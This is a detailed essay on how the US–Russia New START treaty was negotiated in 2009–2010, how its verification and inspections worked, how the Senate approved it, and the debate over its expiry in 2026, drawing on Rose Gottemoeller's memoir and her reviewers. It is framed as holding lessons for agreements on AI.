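# Rose Gottemoeller on the New START negotiation and what it teaches about agreements on AI

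## How the New START talks were conducted, 2009–2010

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and it was in force from February 2011 until February 2026. Rose Gottemoeller, a diplomat who had worked on Soviet and Russian nuclear policy since the 1970s, led the US side in the talks and described them in a memoir, *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (2021). Her account bears on how rivals who distrust each other can agree to limit a technology that both think vital. Governments that want agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem.

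Gottemoeller studied Russian at Georgetown University and in 1978 joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute, where she helped an analyst write a book on the first US–Soviet arms talks. In 1990 and 1991 she was a junior member of the delegation that negotiated START I, the treaty New START replaced. She worked on nuclear security in Bill Clinton's administration and ran the Carnegie Moscow Center, another research institute, from 2006 to 2008. *Policy Impact Spotlight*, a profile from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that Hillary Clinton, about to become secretary of state, interviewed her for the post of assistant secretary for arms control and then proposed that she also be chief negotiator. She later became deputy secretary general of NATO and now teaches at Stanford.

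### What the treaty limited

Arms control between Washington and Moscow has mostly counted delivery vehicles, which are the missiles and heavy bombers that carry warheads to their targets, and the warheads mounted on them. New START set three ceilings for each side, which the U.S. Department of Defense summarises in its guide to the treaty:

- 700 deployed delivery vehicles
- 1,550 deployed warheads
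- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed together

A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile, and it counted as deployed only when it had a missile in it. The third ceiling included empty launchers, which a country could otherwise keep in large numbers and refill. Both sides had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to meet these limits, and each could choose its own mix of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers.

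New START changed some of the counting rules. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten for the heavy Russian SS-18, regardless of how many a given missile carried. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. It counted each bomber as one warhead because neither country still kept bombers loaded and ready on the runway.

The treaty's three ceilings did not cover warheads in storage. In 2021 Gottemoeller put each side's total at about 4,000 warheads, so the treaty covered well under half of either arsenal. She gives the practical reason in her short history of the field, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Satellites can detect missiles and launchers and confirm their destruction, but neither government had been willing to let foreign inspectors into its sensitive warhead facilities.

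The United States and Russia limit their nuclear forces because, if both have roughly equal forces on alert, neither can hope to destroy the other's in a surprise attack and escape retaliation. Gottemoeller said the limit of 1,550 warheads had no deeper logic than this in an interview with Christians for Impact, *Rose Gottemoeller*; negotiators reached it by gradually reducing the much higher totals of the Cold War. At Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, she said in July 2021 that Russia, like the United States, wanted to keep the other side's forces under control. She allowed that Moscow also valued the standing that came with such talks, but she gave this less weight. Her explanation does not depend on trust, which may be the most useful thing about it.

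START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and its inspections and data exchanges would end with it. A 2002 treaty had cut deployed warheads to about 2,200 a side but relied on START I's verification arrangements. When the talks opened in April 2009, the delegations had eight months before the deadline, while START I had taken six years to negotiate, on and off.

### The presidents' framework

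Obama and Medvedev met in London on 1 April 2009 and agreed on a short instruction that the new treaty would reduce strategic offensive arms, meaning long-range missiles and bombers and their warheads. Formal talks began in Rome later that month and moved to Moscow in May. On 6 July in Moscow, the two presidents signed a framework for the rest of the negotiation, which the White House published as *The Joint Understanding for The Start Follow On Treaty* (2009). It set a range of 1,500 to 1,675 for warheads and a much wider range of 500 to 1,100 for delivery vehicles.

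That second range was wide because Moscow pressed for a lower ceiling than Washington wanted. Under START I's rules, the United States had 1,198 delivery vehicles in January 2009 and Russia had 814, according to *START follow-on*, an analysis by the British-American research group BASIC. A ceiling of 1,100 would not have required Russia to make any cuts. The final limit of 700 was below both countries' totals, though the two treaties counted somewhat differently. The delegations added the third ceiling, on launchers, during the talks; it had not been in the framework.

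Gottemoeller puts this backing from both presidents first among her lessons. At a seminar held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington group that works on nuclear dangers, she said that leaders on both sides have to define the objective at the outset. Because Medvedev had committed to the same subject and deadline as Obama, the Russian delegation had little room to stall or bring in new issues. She knew stalling tactics well and liked to cite Nikita Khrushchev's boast that his foreign minister would sit on a block of ice until the other side gave in.

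The presidents backed the talks, but the delegation did the bargaining. In *How to Succeed at Arms Control Despite Tough Odds*, his review of Gottemoeller's book, Linton Brooks (2021) compared her position with his own as the last chief US negotiator of START I. In his day, leaders and foreign ministers agreed on the main numbers at their meetings, and the delegation worked out how to apply them. In 2009 the delegation negotiated the final numbers itself, and the presidents then approved them.

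### At the table in Geneva

The talks took place in Geneva from September 2009. Diplomats led both delegations, which included lawyers, interpreters, weapons specialists and, on the Russian side, several generals. Working groups took separate parts of the text. The American delegation received its formal instructions through a process called backstopping. A committee of officials from the departments concerned, led by Lynn Rusten, agreed on what the delegation could offer. When departments cannot agree, the National Security Council staff decides. Brooks was struck by how few such disputes the book records, which he calls a rarity in American arms control.

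Gottemoeller's counterpart was Anatoly Antonov, head of the arms control department in the Russian foreign ministry. They already knew each other from Moscow, where she had invited him to seminars and had lunch with him, and he had made her the only foreigner in a group of outside experts who advised him. This spared them the long early stage in which negotiators get to know a stranger. It also helped her with what she regards as the real task, which is getting the other negotiator to solve problems instead of reading out instructions. They talked in a mixture of Russian and English, and by the last phase they had a motto, "we'll fix it", as she recalled at a Stanford event that the university's Freeman Spogli Institute wrote up as *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal*.

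The talks were difficult for Gottemoeller even though she already knew people on the Russian side. Early on, a Russian military newspaper complained that the Americans had sent a tough woman whom the Russians would never get the better of. Gottemoeller believes the article was really aimed at Antonov. He had to prove himself, and for a time he used rough tactics, shutting her out of important meetings in the Kremlin. She advises negotiators to expect the other side to try to knock them off balance, and to remember that they can do the same.

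Gottemoeller gives specialists much of the credit for the result. A working group on verification (the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement) spent months on the hardest technical problem, which was how one side's inspectors could count the warheads on the other side's missiles. Its members needed interpreters but shared a technical vocabulary, and she told the Chatham House audience that they reached a "true meeting of minds" after much argument. She doubts that they could have done it by video call, so she has a rule against "drive-by" negotiations, in which officials fly in for a short round and leave again. The nature of the work supports this rule, because the English and Russian texts of a treaty have equal force and negotiators need to test every phrase in both. But one successful negotiation cannot prove it, since nobody ran the same talks through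 short visits.

Rank mattered as well as expertise. When the Russians seemed to be stonewalling on the numerical limits, Gottemoeller asked for Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer, rather than a more senior diplomat. Mullen met his Russian counterpart, Nikolai Makarov, in Geneva. They decided nothing, but by Brooks's account the Russians then began to work seriously on the limits. Brooks thinks Mullen was an excellent choice, because the limits were mainly a military question and the US delegation appears to have had no senior uniformed officer of its own.

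### Pressure from Washington

Much of Gottemoeller's trouble came from her own side. The White House wanted the treaty by December and could not see why the inspection rules took so long. One senior official asked why she could not just "get it done", and others repeatedly told her that she never would. At Thanksgiving, with the delegation forbidden to go home, she hosted a shared dinner in her Geneva apartment. An official rang from the White House at ten at night, while her guests were washing up, to ask why she was not in the office. She told that story at the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs. She explained the technical delays gently, kept the delegation's spirits up and carried on. A review by CEPA, a Washington research institute on European security, contrasts her calm with the frantic urgency the White House wanted.

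Gottemoeller admits that she made a mistake by being too patient with her superiors. She had been in Moscow for the three years before Obama's election and had not worked on his campaign, so she hardly knew the people around him. She relied on official channels to tell them how the talks were going, but those channels did not work. She now thinks she should have found the right people and insisted on speaking to them herself.

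Two reviewers take her side. Olga Oliker's *Negotiators, Take Heed* (2022) found that the delegation met as many obstacles in Washington as from the Russian side. Some in Washington doubted that negotiators needed to meet face to face over time at all. Oliker, a Russia specialist at the International Crisis Group, was somewhat surprised by the book's self-criticism and could not see how anyone would have done better. Brooks says that the Obama White House never fully understood how international negotiations work. He adds that it never gave Gottemoeller the rank of ambassador, which other governments read as a sign of how far a negotiator can speak for her country. He thinks she was too gracious to mention this.

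### Missile defence

The dispute that came closest to sinking the treaty was over missile defence, which the treaty was not meant to cover. Missile defence systems fire interceptors at incoming missiles. If a treaty caps one country's missiles while its rival's interceptors keep improving, the capped force may eventually be unable to get through, and so no longer deter an attack. American officials made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, and it baffled him. By 2009 the two sides had switched positions, with Russia seeking limits on American interceptors and the United States refusing them.

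Gottemoeller answered in Geneva that the London instruction covered offensive arms only, but the Russians kept returning to the subject. Men on her delegation told her that she was too even-tempered and had to show some anger, so one day she shouted at the Russians about it. The Russians were surprised, and her colleagues were jubilant. She describes the outburst as street theatre, staged partly for her own side, and says she needed it only once more, when the Russians withdrew some important compromises in November.

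Her mandate was a little less clear than she makes it sound. Obama had signed the July framework, which promised a provision on "the interrelationship of strategic offensive and strategic defensive arms". Antonov's team could cite that text whenever they raised interceptors, although it did not commit the United States to any limit on them.

The worst moment came at the end of 2009. Gottemoeller heard that Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, had walked into a meeting of Russia's security council and struck out one item after another on the negotiators' list. Some weeks later he told an audience in Vladivostok that the treaty was a waste of time because it did not cover missile defence. She went to bed thinking the talks were over. By morning the news agencies had taken the story down, and she is convinced that Medvedev had overruled Putin. The Russians did return to the talks, but the evidence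 that Medvedev intervened is thin, consisting of a second-hand account and a missing news report. Nor did Putin's words disappear. The Arms Control Association's *START Stalls; Talks Continue* reports that a State Department spokesman publicly answered his remarks on missile defence, apparently the same ones, on 29 December.

In mid-January 2010 Mullen and James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, flew to Moscow to settle open points on verification, including the sharing of data from missile flight tests. The presidents approved a deal in principle by telephone on 27 January, the Arms Control Association reported in *New START Near "Finish Line," Timing Unclear*, and Gottemoeller returned to Geneva on 1 February to help draft the final text. Missile defence then came up again because Romania had just announced that it would host American interceptors, apparently before Washington had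 told Moscow. In a call that month Medvedev asked for concessions, and Obama's advisers later described the president's reply to reporters. In the version that Ploughshares carried in *Obama intervened often in START negotiations*, Obama said, "Dmitry, we agreed," and added that he would sooner lose the treaty than go down that path.

The two countries put the settlement in the preamble, a non-binding statement of shared views that opens the treaty. In it, they recognised that offensive and defensive arms are linked, that the link will matter more as offensive arsenals shrink, and that existing defences do not undermine either side's offensive forces. The treaty proper has one restriction on missile defence, which bars both countries from putting interceptors in launchers built for long-range missiles, or such missiles in launchers built for interceptors. Five American silos that already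 held interceptors were exempt, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that the US military had no plans to convert any more. Both governments also issued their own non-binding statements on missile defence. Neither had changed its position, but the agreed wording allowed both to sign despite their disagreement.

### The signing, and what reviewers made of it

Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, a year after the London meeting and four months after START I lapsed. The talks had missed that deadline, but Gottemoeller still credits it with their speed. It also affected the text. She told CFR's *Podcast Takeover* that, with both presidents pressing to finish, she and her lawyer, Paul Dean, added a clause allowing one extension of up to five years, so that a later president could prolong the treaty without returning to the Senate.

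Lawyers, linguists and technical experts stayed in Geneva to make the English and Russian versions of the annexes match. At one point the exhausted Russian team left for the airport to take a break in Moscow. Gottemoeller's superior, Ellen Tauscher, called to ask how she had let them go. Within the hour, ash from a volcano in Iceland had closed the airport, and the Russians turned back. Gottemoeller and Antonov gave them the weekend off.

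One of Brooks's two complaints concerns the annexes. To save time, Gottemoeller had suggested that the presidents sign the treaty and its main protocol and leave the detailed verification annexes for a later agreement. The White House rejected the idea. Brooks was surprised that she proposed it, since in the Cold War it would have enraged conservatives, who insisted that the president personally sign each of START I's verification annexes. He also disputes something she told her delegation near the end of the talks, when Washington sent two senior officials to "assist" her. She reassured the delegation that an even larger group had arrived at the same stage of the START I talks, but Brooks, who was at those talks, says no such group came.

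Of the book's two reviewers, Brooks has been Gottemoeller's friend for almost four decades, and Oliker has met her several times. Both admire the book, and Oliker calls it a master class. But Oliker also finds little soul-searching in it about American policy, and notes that conditions in 2009 were favorable, since both governments wanted a replacement for START I and relations were fairly good. Some of what the delegations agreed to caused trouble later. Each side could convert launchers so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, but the treaty did not address whether a conversion could be reversed, and Moscow complained that the American method for submarine tubes was reversible.

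Oliker and Brooks differ on how widely the experience applies. Oliker thinks it applies well beyond Russia and nuclear weapons, because any negotiator has to bargain at home as well as abroad and needs time and expertise to do so. Brooks warns against treating Gottemoeller's approach as a recipe even for the next nuclear treaty, which he expected to involve missile defence, long-range conventional weapons, space, cyberspace and AI. They are talking about different things, and Oliker is probably right about the craft of negotiating. Brooks's warning applies most to the lesson Gottemoeller puts first. She could refuse to negotiate over interceptors because Medvedev had accepted a narrow agenda in London before she began negotiating, and no delegation, however skilled, can secure that acceptance on its own.

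## What each side agreed to show the other

Neither government meant to take the other's word for its numbers. Brooks says START I's main limits would fit on a single page, while the details, most of them about verification, filled several hundred pages. New START also consists mostly of verification rules.

Suppose a country has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with an average of 4.5 warheads, and 60 bombers, which count as one warhead each. That makes 400 + 1,080 + 60 = 1,540 warheads on 700 delivery vehicles, just inside the treaty's limits. If the country secretly raises the average on its submarine missiles to five, the total goes up to 1,660 warheads, 110 over the limit, but satellite photographs would still show the same silos, submarines and bombers. Someone has to inspect the missiles in person to check the number of warheads.

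### How the parts check one another

Each country watched the other mainly with its own satellites, radars and other monitoring tools, which treaties call national technical means. In Article X of the *New START Treaty*, each side promised not to interfere with the other's tools or hide its forces from them, though it could still use ordinary covers at missile bases and shelters against the weather. The treaty also restricted where weapons could be. For example, deployed land-based launchers had to stay at missile bases, and a missile in transit between sites had to arrive within 30 days. A missile found anywhere else was therefore evidence of a violation, even if nobody knew how many missiles there were in total.

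The two governments also kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons. They exchanged a full update twice a year and in between sent notifications whenever a missile or bomber moved or changed status. These messages went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices each government runs for this purpose. The State Department (2023) explained that most of the notifications were meant to help each side verify the other's compliance, especially in combination with inspections.

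Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a code that its owner could never change, to link the weapon to its records. Russia was slow to accept the idea, and Brooks credits Admiral Mullen with helping to win Moscow's approval. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* let each country choose the code's size and the technology used to apply it. The code went on the missile's first stage, with a copy on the canister if the missile had one.

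When a missile travels from its base to a repair plant, its owner reports the move and gives the missile's identifier. Satellites may observe the transport, and inspectors who visit the plant later can read the identifier. If they found a missile that the database listed somewhere else, the owner would have to explain it. To keep one extra missile secret, a government would have to hide it from satellites and keep it away from every site that inspectors might choose, for as long as the missile existed.

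Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The State Department divides them into ten Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites that held only non-deployed ones. Type Two inspectors could also confirm that the other side had converted or destroyed a weapon, or that it was not misusing a site it had declared closed. Questions the inspectors could not settle on the spot went to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

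### One warhead inspection, step by step

Type One inspections included the warhead count. The inspectors landed at an agreed airport, in civilian clothes, and had four hours to name the base they wanted to see. Within an hour after they named it, the host had to freeze the base. No missile could leave, nor could any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one. Submarines had to stay in the waters around the base, and crews could not start fitting or removing warheads.

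The hosts brief the inspectors at the base, stating how many warheads are on each deployed missile there and which launchers are empty. *New START*, an article Gottemoeller wrote in 2010 while the treaty was before the Senate, describes this briefing as more detailed than the START I version. The inspectors choose one missile for the warhead count only after the briefing. They also choose one empty launcher, if there is one, to confirm that it is empty. The order is essential because the hosts must commit to a figure for every missile before they know which one the inspectors will pick.

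If the chosen missile is in a silo, the inspectors first confirm they are at the right one by comparing its position, taken from a satellite receiver, with the declared coordinates. The receiver belongs to the host, so the inspectors have already tested it at points whose position both sides know and sealed it in a case for the journey. They watch the silo door open from no more than 50 metres away. If the hosts take the missile's front section, which carries the warheads, to another building, the inspectors follow the vehicle and keep it in sight.

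The hosts may prepare the missile's front section in private, but first the inspectors check the room for other warheads and then watch or seal the exits. Inside, the hosts remove the missile's nose covering, known as the shroud, and put a separate cover over each warhead. Inspectors may measure a rigid cover before the hosts fit it, which makes it harder to hide two warheads under one cover. Each inspector then gets up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away and count the covered shapes. Afterwards the inspectors check the room again, including under the shroud, for warheads the hosts might have left out of the count.

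A front section may also carry decoys or ballast, which do not count as warheads. The hosts must satisfy the inspectors that these objects are not nuclear, and may use a neutron detector to do so. They take two readings of the natural background, at least 50 metres from the missile, and average them. An object passes if its reading is no higher than this average plus four times the average's square root. If the average is 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Such counts vary by chance by roughly their square root, so a harmless object should almost never fail.

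The treaty counted re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Conventional warheads on missiles also counted toward the nuclear limit, so inspectors never needed to know what a cone contained, and nobody pointed the detector at the warheads to prove that they were nuclear.

### The chances of catching a violation

Opening one missile per visit gives inspectors a very small sample. Suppose a base has 50 missiles and five of them secretly carry too many warheads. Inspectors who open one at random have a 10% chance of finding a violation. With ten independent choices, their chance of finding at least one is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and with 20 it is about 88%.

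Real inspectors would do worse than this at catching such a small violation, because the calculation assumes that all ten of a year's Type One inspections go to one base. In practice, they had to cover every missile, submarine and bomber base in the country. But five missiles with three extra warheads each would add only 15 warheads, about 1% of the limit. A government that wanted a real military advantage would have to overload many more missiles, which would make the violation much easier to detect. If half the missiles at the base carried too many warheads, checking four at random would find at least one of them 94% of the time.

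Gottemoeller argues that short-notice access deters cheating as well as detecting it. This is plausible but very hard to test, because a country deterred by inspections looks exactly like one that never wanted to cheat.

### What the two sides dropped from START I

American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases in July 1988, under an earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles. When START I inspections began in the winter of 1995, Americans stood knee-deep in snow for three or four hours at a time, going over the rules with their Russian escorts. Both New START delegations included veterans of these visits, who knew which procedures were worth keeping.

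According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the new system was cheaper and less complex than the old one. The most visible cut was in inspections, from 28 a year to 18. Gottemoeller defended the cut by pointing out that the Soviet Union had declared 70 sites for inspection under START I, while Russia now had 35. She was defending her own treaty, but the figures support her, since the number of inspections allowed per site rose from 0.4 a year to about 0.5. Inspectors also did more on each visit. START I had four types of short-notice inspection, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, a Type One inspection under the new treaty combined two jobs that had needed separate visits, checking the declared data and counting warheads. Commanders on both sides liked having fewer visits, because an inspection disrupts a working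 base.

The United States also gave up some access. Under START I, American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside the plant at Votkinsk where Russia assembled long-range missiles, and they left when that treaty expired. New START had no such post. Its rules applied to a new missile only once it left the factory, and the United States then tracked it through Russian notifications, its own satellites and later inspections.

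The two sides found it hardest to agree on telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. START I required both sides to share it, partly because it helped check the fixed number of warheads that the treaty assigned to each type of missile. New START dropped those fixed numbers, so neither side needed the data to check compliance, but the United States still wanted it to learn about new Russian missiles.

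Moscow was probably reluctant for two reasons. Russia was testing new long-range missiles and the United States was not, so the Americans would have learned more than the Russians from equal sharing. Flight data might also have helped American engineers improve the interceptors that Moscow was already complaining about. The two sides agreed to exchange data once a year on an equal number of launches, up to five each, and each country chose which of its own launches to share. Gottemoeller describes the exchange as a transparency measure rather than part of verification. That is fair, because a government that picks its own launches can withhold data from its most interesting tests.

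### The system in operation

The first American inspection team arrived in Russia on 13 April 2011, about two months after the treaty took effect, according to the State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enhancing U.S. Security Through Treaties* (2011) reports that the two governments had exchanged more than 1,000 notifications by August. Gottemoeller told reporters, in remarks carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2012, that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one a day or so later. The official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, shows that by October 2012, with four months left in the treaty's second year, the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12.

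By the US government's count, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. All the inspections took place before March 2020, when the pandemic stopped them. The two countries together were allowed 36 a year, so they must have used almost their whole quota for nine years. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that they were still exchanging notifications in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

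Russia's suspension of the treaty in February 2023 ended the notifications and left the United States to rely on its own monitoring. In *Strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment*, her testimony to a Senate committee, Gottemoeller (2026) said that this monitoring had confirmed Russia was staying within all three limits. Her claim is easier to accept for missiles and launchers, which satellites can see, than for warheads, because without inspectors the United States could probably only estimate how many each missile carried.

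### What stayed hidden

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described a general problem with arms control agreements. To prove that it is complying, a country has to open its forces to a rival, who may then learn where those forces are weak. The country has to show enough to be believed, but if it shows too much, it may be less safe than it would be with no agreement. Rivals can therefore reach a deal only if there is some arrangement that proves compliance without revealing enough to help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman think the lack of such arrangements helps explain why arms control is rare.

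New START dealt with this by dividing control of the inspection. The inspectors chose the base and the missile, and the hosts controlled almost everything else, including when the silo opened and where the inspectors stood. If an inspector wanted a photograph of something suspicious, the hosts took it with their own camera. They could also impound any equipment that seemed able to do more than the inspection required. The inspectors learned how many warheads were on one missile but not how those warheads worked. Both sides benefited from these restrictions, because the Russians had the same rights at American bases as the Americans had at Russian ones.

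The nature of the weapons made the problem easier. Satellites had long since found the silos, which cannot move, so declaring their positions revealed little. Submarines are much safer when their locations are secret, and inspectors could visit them only at their bases. The treaty also barred each government from publishing coordinates, site plans or identifiers without the other's consent, which kept the details from other countries.

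Since the limits left out stored warheads, inspectors didn't count them. When a country took a warhead off a missile, the other side had no right to find out where it went. In the invented force, if each of the 400 single-warhead missiles had room for three, the country could load another 800 warheads from storage. Inspectors might detect the loading, but they could not have known beforehand whether the country had 800 spare warheads. The treaty also counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry a dozen or more nuclear weapons, so the 60 bombers in the example might deliver over 700. The treaty did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

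Successive American governments have wanted the next treaty to limit warheads directly, including those in storage. Gottemoeller told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that this would require verification methods nobody had tried before, because warheads are the most sensitive objects either country owns. Counting cones on a missile works because everyone accepts that a cone in that position is a warhead. In a storage bunker, inspectors would have to confirm that a closed container held a warhead without learning anything about the warhead's design.

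## Senate approval in 2010 and the treaty's end in 2026

After the two presidents signed New START, the Senate had to give its advice and consent before the treaty could take effect. That required the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and by December 2010 the Democrats and their independent allies held only 58 of the 100 seats. In her memoir, Gottemoeller treats the campaign for Republican votes as a tough negotiation in its own right.

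### The bargain with the Senate

Senators could not easily rewrite the treaty, because any change to its text would have sent it back to Moscow. They bargained instead over the resolution of ratification, the document in which the Senate approves a treaty and sets the terms of its approval. The resolution's conditions bind the president, its understandings record how the United States reads the text, and its declarations state the Senate's intentions. Senators could also hold out for promises unrelated to Russia.

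The administration sent officials and military commanders to hearings and answered more than 900 written questions. Many senators worried about missile defence. The preamble's sentence linking offensive and defensive arms had made it possible for both governments to sign, but Republicans asked whether it gave Moscow a say over American interceptors. They had some reason to ask, since Russia had declared at the signing that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its forces. Officials replied that a preamble creates no obligations. Patrick O'Reilly, the general who ran the Missile Defense Agency, testified that New START restricted his test programme less than START I had.

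In December 2010 John McCain proposed deleting the sentence from the preamble, which would have required new negotiations with Russia. The Senate rejected his proposal by 59 votes to 37. Obama wrote to Senate leaders the same day, promising to go ahead with the planned missile defences in Europe. The Senate's resolution includes an understanding that the preamble imposes no legal obligation.

The other large issue was money. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Republicans' leading voice on nuclear weapons, argued that the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads were decaying. Obama had already planned to spend about $80 billion on them over ten years, and in November he raised the figure to about $85 billion. He also planned to spend more than $100 billion on new missiles, submarines and bombers. Kyl, who had pressed hardest for the money, voted against the treaty anyway. But Lamar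 Alexander of Tennessee, whose state has a large warhead plant, cited the $85 billion when he announced that he would vote for the treaty, so the money probably did win votes.

People who want fewer nuclear weapons have never much liked this kind of bargain. The Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026) lists several criticisms of arms control, including that governments use it to get votes for larger arms programmes. Gottemoeller has continued to support both arms control and modernisation. In her *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an "Arms Race 2.0"* (2025), she put finishing the modernisation programme ahead of any new talks.

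The resolution also required the president to seek talks with Russia on shorter-range nuclear weapons within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and to report to the Senate every January on whether Russia was complying. Under one of its declarations, any agreement that materially changes the treaty's obligations should come back to the Senate. Marshall Billingslea, an arms control envoy in Donald Trump's first administration, quoted that declaration in *Arms Race 2.0* (2025), his testimony at the December hearing.

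The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65 votes to pass.

### Extension and suspension

Trump's first administration did not use the clause that allowed one extension. According to Timothy Morrison, who worked on the issue in that White House, the administration was willing to extend the treaty for a year if Russia agreed to negotiate a cap on all warheads, but the two governments never completed such a deal. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. They also opened talks on what might follow the treaty, but these ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the following year.

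Russia did not let inspections resume after the pandemic. It blocked American visits in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission in November, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) recounts. The State Department found Russia in breach of the treaty in January 2023, and in February Putin announced he was suspending Russia's participation. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, his terms for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks.

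The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. In March 2023 it retaliated by withholding its own data, and in June it stopped sending notifications. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

### Whether the limits held

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), one of the annual reports the Senate demanded in 2010, is a good official source for testing Gottemoeller's claim that American monitoring confirmed Russia was within all three limits. It covers 2024. The department had high confidence that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the limits that year. But it thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department could not certify compliance and called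 this a serious concern, though not a threat to national security.

In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. At that level, ordinary maintenance can push the total over. Suppose a submarine with 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads, returns to service a few weeks before a similar one unloads its missiles for a long refit. During those weeks, Russia has 64 more deployed warheads than usual, about 4% of the limit. Under a working treaty, Russia would have notified the United States of both changes, and the Americans could have tracked the rise and fall in the count.

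Gottemoeller suggested something similar when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked her about it in February 2026. She said that if Russia had been notifying the United States that it was taking submarines out of deployment, that might account for the difference. The State Department agrees that such movements change the count but did not say that they explain the possible excess, so her account is plausible but unproven.

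Her wording has also shifted. In December 2025 she told senators that Russia had not started a build-up beyond the limits, and a footnote to her testimony quotes the department's doubts in full. The evidence supports that qualified statement. In February she said the United States had been "able to confirm the deployments", which goes further than the department did. The department said that data exchanges and inspections supply information about warheads that satellites and radars cannot provide on their own, though some uncertainty would have remained even with exchanges and inspections.

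Still, nobody has published evidence of a large breach. Admiral Charles Richard, a former commander of American nuclear forces who opposed keeping the limits, was asked at the February hearing whether Russia was already exceeding them. "Probably not," he said. "Might." Russia seems to have roughly kept to the limits for three years without inspectors, but the United States became steadily less sure that it was doing so.

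### Two positions in six months

In July 2025, about six months before New START expired, Gottemoeller wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear arms control enters uncharted territory* that she was not "gunning for an extension" of it. She argued that the next treaty had to be "wholly owned" by Trump because only he could get the Senate to approve it. Democrats and independents had 47 seats that year, so with every senator voting, a treaty would have needed 20 Republicans, seven more than New START won in 2010. Extending a treaty that Obama had signed and Biden had prolonged was unlikely to win that many. An extension was also legally unavailable because the treaty's terms allowed only the one already used, as the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) points out.

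On 22 September Putin offered to keep to the three limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters in October that it sounded like a good idea. By December Gottemoeller was arguing for accepting the offer, in her Senate testimony and in *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires* (2025), an article she wrote with help from Paul Dean, the lawyer from her Geneva delegation.

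The two positions are compatible. In December she backed a "handshake", in which each president would declare that he would respect the treaty's numerical limits. This would require no negotiation and, as she saw it, no treaty for the Senate to approve. It would also give Trump time to negotiate a treaty of his own. She told senators it would be an easy win for him as a nuclear peacemaker, which follows from her view in July that nothing would pass unless it belonged to him.

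She also wanted Trump to improve on the offer. The treaty was in force until 5 February, so both sides could have restarted inspections and data exchanges at once, under rules their staffs already knew. Each would then have had up-to-date information about the other's forces at the start of the year without a treaty. She described restarting them as flipping a switch. That was optimistic, because Putin had halted them over Ukraine and the war was still going on.

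Her main argument for the extra year was about upload, the loading of stored warheads onto missiles with room for them. The Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel on which she and Billingslea had both served, reported to Congress in 2023 that Russia could load many more warheads if it dropped the limits. China was also expanding its arsenal and might have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Gottemoeller did not want the United States to face both build-ups at once when a year's restraint might delay one of them.

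More generally, Gottemoeller told the Armed Services Committee that deterrence and arms control are "symbiotic". A country deters most reliably when it knows what its opponent has, and agreements supply that knowledge. Without it, planners assume the worst and may spend money on nuclear forces when conventional forces need it more. She added that negotiations themselves have some deterrent value, because an American official can tell a Russian one that the United States knows what Russia is doing.

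### The case against another year

Richard accepts much of this. He told the committee that arms control strengthens deterrence if it covers all the main powers and all their weapons, and includes verification with consequences for cheating. Putin's offer met none of these conditions. It left out China, Russia's shorter-range weapons, and Russia's new nuclear-powered missiles and torpedoes, and it included no inspections. Richard also gave inspections less weight than Gottemoeller did. He said they narrow the uncertainty in intelligence estimates, but that this is minor compared with the forces Russia and China could build without any limit.

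Senator Tim Kaine pressed Richard on what the United States would lose. Richard had said that without verification there could be little confidence in Russian compliance. Kaine replied that this was already the case and would not change the day after the treaty expired. Richard agreed, and said the real disadvantage was that the United States could not rearrange its own forces to deal with China.

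To comply with New START, the United States had closed four missile tubes on each of its Ohio-class submarines and removed the nuclear equipment from about a third of its B-52 bombers. Billingslea said that reopening the tubes would take two to three years and could not happen while the limits applied. Gottemoeller answered that another year under the limits would not delay planning and preparation, and that the rule counting each bomber as one warhead already allowed some flexibility.

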